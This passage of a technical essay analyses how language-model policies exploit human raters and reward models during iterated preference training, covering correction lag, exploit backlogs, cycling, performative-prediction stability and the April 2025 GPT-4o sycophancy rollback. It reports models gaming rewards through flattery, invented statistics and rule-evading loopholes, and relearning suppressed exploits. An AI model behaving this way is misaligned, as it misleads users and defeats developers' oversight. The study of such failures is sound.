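For comparison data, a developer could replace a rater's general severity with the penalty that rater gives a particular exploit. This would show which raters have adapted and when. The model suits gradual change better than sudden change, so a rater who learns to spot the exploit overnight would appear to learn it over several periods.

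Asking raters about their own standards is unlikely to work as well. In *On the same page*, medical examiners could not accurately estimate how strict they were, and their estimates got worse after feedback on their marking.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a system that either answers a question itself or passes it to an expert, depending partly on how accurate the expert has recently been. They were motivated partly by real image-labelling data in which nine annotators passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

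One study simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three of its real annotators. For the expert with the sharpest decline, a system that accounted for time was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a standard system that did not. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to confirm.

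Most of the improvement came from learning in advance how each expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. Rater adaptation is likely to be such a departure, because nobody knows beforehand when a rater will recognize a new exploit.

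The method also needs correct answers to check the expert against. Pairs with known flaws could supply some of them. The developer should estimate reliability separately for each kind of exploit, because a single score would average a rater's new skill at spotting flattery with an unchanged tendency to be fooled by false quotations.

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely consults an expert can't detect when that expert recovers. Similarly, if a rater was easily fooled in the first month and therefore received few comparisons afterwards, the developer would have almost no labels to show whether the rater had since learned to recognise the exploit. The developer could keep collecting that evidence by sending every rater a small random share of comparisons, whatever their current estimated reliability.

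## When delayed correction catches up, cycles or falls behind

By the time the policy is trained on raters' changed judgements, it may have found several other exploits. A late correction can still help, because the policy is usually still using the old exploit. Over many rounds, the outcome depends on whether corrections remove exploits as fast as the policy finds them.

### Why a late correction can still work

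A penalty can still help after the policy has learned a new exploit, because the policy rarely stops using the old one. Training reduces a habit when the reward for it falls, and a new exploit doesn't lower the reward for an old one. A single reply can use both, for example by opening with flattery and citing an invented statistic.

Suppose exploits A and B can occur in the same response, their rewards add up, and the starting model uses them independently. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of using A are then the starting odds multiplied by exp(A's reward/β), regardless of B. If the starting model uses A in 1% of responses and A earns 5β, the optimal policy uses A in 60% of responses, whether it has found no other exploits or fifty. If raters eventually change their judgement and A's reward falls to −β, its share drops to about 0.4%. This drop is the same in round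 40 as in round 4, but by round 40 users have put up with A for much longer.

Exploits do pile up in practice. By the end of Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the average reply contained more than four known habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often over several generations. Early tests of GPT-5.5 still showed the habit.

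A reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality caused the model's frequent mentions of goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other modes. Training had spread the habit to those modes, which produced the remaining third of mentions. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026 and removed the reward. The fault lay in the reward rather than in any rater's taste, but the case shows that a correction can come several model versions late, when the problem is still substantial.

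The argument is weaker when exploits would occupy the same place in a reply. A reply has only one opening sentence, so a policy that finds an opening with a higher reward will use the old one less. Penalising the old opening then changes little at first, but it stops the policy from going back to that opening if raters later turn against the new one.

### The size of the backlog

Suppose the policy finds two new exploits per round, and each lasts three rounds before a penalty removes it. At any time, the exploits from the last three rounds are active, which makes six. In general,

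average number active = new exploits per round × average lag in rounds

This is Little's law, a standard result about queues. Halving the lag to 1.5 rounds halves the backlog to three exploits. The lag in iterated training is at least about one round, so two exploits would remain active even if raters recognised every exploit immediately.

Shorter rounds may help less than this suggests. Suppose the three-week lag consists of a one-week round and two weeks for raters to learn, and the policy still finds two exploits a week. Half-week rounds would cut the lag to two and a half weeks and the backlog from six exploits to five. Training that halves the raters' learning time would cut the backlog to four, even with one-week rounds.

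Exploits also differ widely in how long they last, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that of the two new exploits per round, 1.8 are obvious and last one round, while 0.2 are subtle and last 20 rounds. The obvious ones account for 1.8 exploits in the backlog and the subtle ones for 4. Subtle exploits are a tenth of the discoveries but 69% of the backlog, and probably an even larger share of the harm.

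These figures assume that the policy finds exploits at a steady rate, that every exploit eventually gets a penalty, that the penalty lasts, and that corrections don't create new exploits. If each correction instead causes c new exploits on average, correcting those causes c² more, and so on. For c < 1, each original exploit then leads to 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) exploits in total, including itself, and the backlog of six becomes 6/(1 − c).

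| New exploits caused by each correction | Active on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 30 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

At c = 1, each correction replaces one exploit with another, and the policy finds two more by itself each round. Displacement doesn't necessarily raise c to 1, because c counts only exploits that would not otherwise have appeared. If a penalty on A only makes the policy use B more often, B was already in the backlog and so doesn't count.

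Faster discovery has a similar effect. If the number of new exploits per round doubles every ten rounds, perhaps because the models become more capable, the backlog doubles too unless the lag halves just as often. The lag can't keep halving, because the schedule sets a minimum.

Developers can give the policy less opportunity to find exploits by optimising it less in each round. Beigi and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained their exploit-seeking Hacker against the Auditor. The Hacker got no useful signal if the Auditor learned too fast, and the Auditor missed new exploits if it learned too slowly. After a warm-up with updates at fixed intervals, they updated the Auditor only when the Hacker was evading it. Developers can't speed up human raters this way, but they can pause policy training until new comparisons catch up.

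### Three long-run outcomes

Wolf and colleagues ask whether iterated training solves overoptimisation, postpones it, or repeats it in new forms. For rater exploits, these possibilities correspond to convergence, a growing backlog and cycling, respectively.

Convergence requires the policy to run out of exploits or find them ever more slowly. Suppose there are 20 exploits and each round the policy finds a tenth of those it hasn't yet found. With a correction lag of three rounds, the backlog of uncorrected exploits falls to about 2.6 after ten rounds and 0.9 after twenty.

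The simulation by Wolf and colleagues looks like the early part of such a process, because most of the improvement came by the third round. However, the average scores made the results look somewhat better than they were. They also compared the whole distribution of reward-model scores with the distribution of gold scores, and in every round the two distributions diverged again once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point. The loop also had an easier task than one with human raters, because its gold model was fixed.

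In cycling, an old exploit returns after its correction has worked. Suppose a developer trains the reward model on only the last five batches. Raters take three rounds to correct an exploit, and the policy stops using it. Five rounds later, the last comparisons that penalised it drop out of the data. If the reward model then favours the exploit again, the policy can learn it again, and a new cycle of about eight rounds begins. The exploit is active for three of the eight rounds, or 38%. If the same raters are still there and object within one round, the share falls to one round in six, or 17%, but if they have left, their replacements need the full three rounds.

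The policy may also relearn an exploit faster than it first learned it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward with three known kinds of exploit. After about 180 steps, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a correct reward for 80 steps. The rate of exploitation fell to 3%, but a direct test for reasoning about exploits found no measurable decline. When they brought back the faulty reward, the rate of exploitation reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training.

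This gives developers another reason to restart each round from the original model, which never learned the exploit. They can also keep a permanent collection of comparisons against old exploits. Beigi and colleagues keep a fixed number of past exploits for retraining the Auditor, and when the collection is full they drop those the Auditor now recognises easily. Dropping easy examples would be risky for a reward model refitted from scratch each round, because it may recognise an example easily only while it trains on it.

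The third possibility is that correction falls behind and the backlog grows. Liu, Mou and colleagues came closest to testing endless correction in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to score well under simulated rules for areas such as airline tickets and drug patents. After each iteration, the system added a rule to close each successful loophole, and a strategy that broke any of these added rules earned nothing.

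In five environments that ran for 100 iterations, most scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later strategies kept the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the model's first loophole, but it still found most of the known ones.

The number of open loopholes didn't necessarily grow, because the system closed each one almost immediately. But new loopholes continued to be discovered, and with the longer lag of human raters, steady discovery would sustain a backlog indefinitely. The setup also encouraged novelty more than preference training does, since it gave extra reward to any strategy that beat the best score so far.

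The backlog grows without limit only if some exploits are never corrected or new ones appear ever faster. The first case is easy to produce. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models could exploit the reward in ways that a detector caught and in ways that it missed. When training penalised the detected cases, the policies ended up with a high rate of undetected ones. If raters learn to recognise only nine in ten exploits, a policy that finds two per round accumulates ten permanent ones in 50 rounds, however fast the raters correct the rest.

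### When repeated retraining settles down

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies models that change the data developers later use to retrain them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework. For example, when a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers who follow the prediction may fill the road.

For preference training, let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and D(θ) for the comparisons that raters make once a policy has trained against it. Repeated retraining means

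θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

where t counts the retrainings. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < m / L

Each letter measures one part of the loop:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε.
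- L is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most L. The original paper writes β for this, which here always means the strength of the KL penalty.
- m is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A higher m means a more sharply defined best model.

Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εL. With a curvature of at least m, the best model then moves by at most εL/m. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to at most 0.1% of what it was, and with a ratio of 0.9, to at most 35%. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions on ε, L and m does not hold.

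Preference training breaks several of the assumptions. A neural network's loss has no guaranteed minimum curvature, so m may not exist. The policy's sensitivity to reward can also be very high under strong optimisation. With β at 0.1, raising an exploit's reward by 0.5 points multiplies its odds at the optimum by about 148. A stronger KL penalty would lower this sensitivity and help the loop settle.

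The most serious problem is that the basic framework leaves out memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that its environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But raters' reactions depend on what they have already read. After a month of reading flattery, a rater judges the next flattering response differently than before, and differently from a new recruit, even if the policy is the same.

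Two results from 2026 relax these assumptions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, begin with a simple loop. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the model is retrained only on the latest outcome, its predictions alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. If it is retrained on the average of all past outcomes, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and they converge to 1/2.

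They prove that this holds much more generally. If a learning method's average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and the developer chooses at random among all the models trained so far, this mixture becomes stable however the data respond. A similar guarantee holds when the data depend on the entire history of models, as with raters who learn and leave. Over the whole sequence, no fixed reward model would have predicted the comparisons noticeably better on average.

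This reassurance is limited, because developers release their newest model, not a random one from the archive. The learning guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use also assume simpler losses than those of neural networks. And a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A reward model that correctly predicts raters' approval of an exploit they can't recognise would be stable in this way.

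The second result concerns what the loop converges to. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, divides an outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that follows the model's own prediction. On a video site, for example, watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the site displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. Each retraining then gives

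new prediction = (q + h × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where q is the independent part, h is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. If h lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to q / (1 + δ − h). With h at 0.9 and no penalty, they settle at 10q, which is ten times too large but still ranks the videos correctly. With h at 2 and no penalty, they grow without limit, while setting δ to 2 brings them back to q.

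Hardt also allows q and h to change over time, as long as the feedback stays below this limit. If q and h eventually settle, the predictions converge to the value for the settled state. If q and h repeat with a fixed period, so do the predictions. Applied loosely to raters, this means a late but lasting change of judgement can still determine the final result. A developer who rotates the same panels on a regular schedule could instead get a policy that cycles with them. If raters never stop liking flattery, that preference is part of q, and retraining will preserve it.

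Keeping old data makes the loop steadier but slower. Hardt shows this for language models trained on human text and text from earlier models. Suppose half of each round's new text is human. If developers train only on the new text, the model's distance from the human distribution halves every round, so about 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If they also keep everything from earlier rounds, and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, 34% remains after ten rounds and 11% after a hundred. Pooling comparisons across rounds dilutes raters' changed judgement for a similar reason.

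### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o is an unusually well-dated example of people noticing and removing an exploit. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

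Before release, the automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The results suggested the users liked the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the user results and released the update.

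| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI changed the system prompt a little over three days after the release began and completed the full rollback after about five. Neither step required new comparisons or a new reward model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, so changing it affects every reply without any training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If it had waited for the next update to correct the problem, users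 might have had the sycophantic model for more than two months.

The exploit was older than five days, since the test users and the experts had already encountered it. The slow step was acting on what people had noticed. The experts were uneasy before the release, but their impression was vague, the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI had no rule that allowed such an impression to block a launch.

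The episode is weaker evidence that individual raters adapt. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of the test users who had liked the model later changed their minds. Those who objected after the release may have been different people, or may have used the model for longer. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, does suggest that time played a part. In it, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop.

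Unlike a penalty, a rollback removes from the backlog every exploit that arrived with the update, including those nobody has recognised, but it also removes the improvements. It leaves the reward unchanged, so training another update on the same signals could bring the sycophancy back. OpenAI therefore said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, test for sycophancy before deployment, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

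Users' approval can also outlast a developer's correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so intensely that it restored the old model for paying users within about 24 hours, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*. Users protested again when OpenAI finally retired the model in February 2026. They were not asking for the withdrawn April version, and they may have valued the model's warmth more than any flattery. But if users like these also supply the thumbs-up signal, training will keep rewarding the style they miss.
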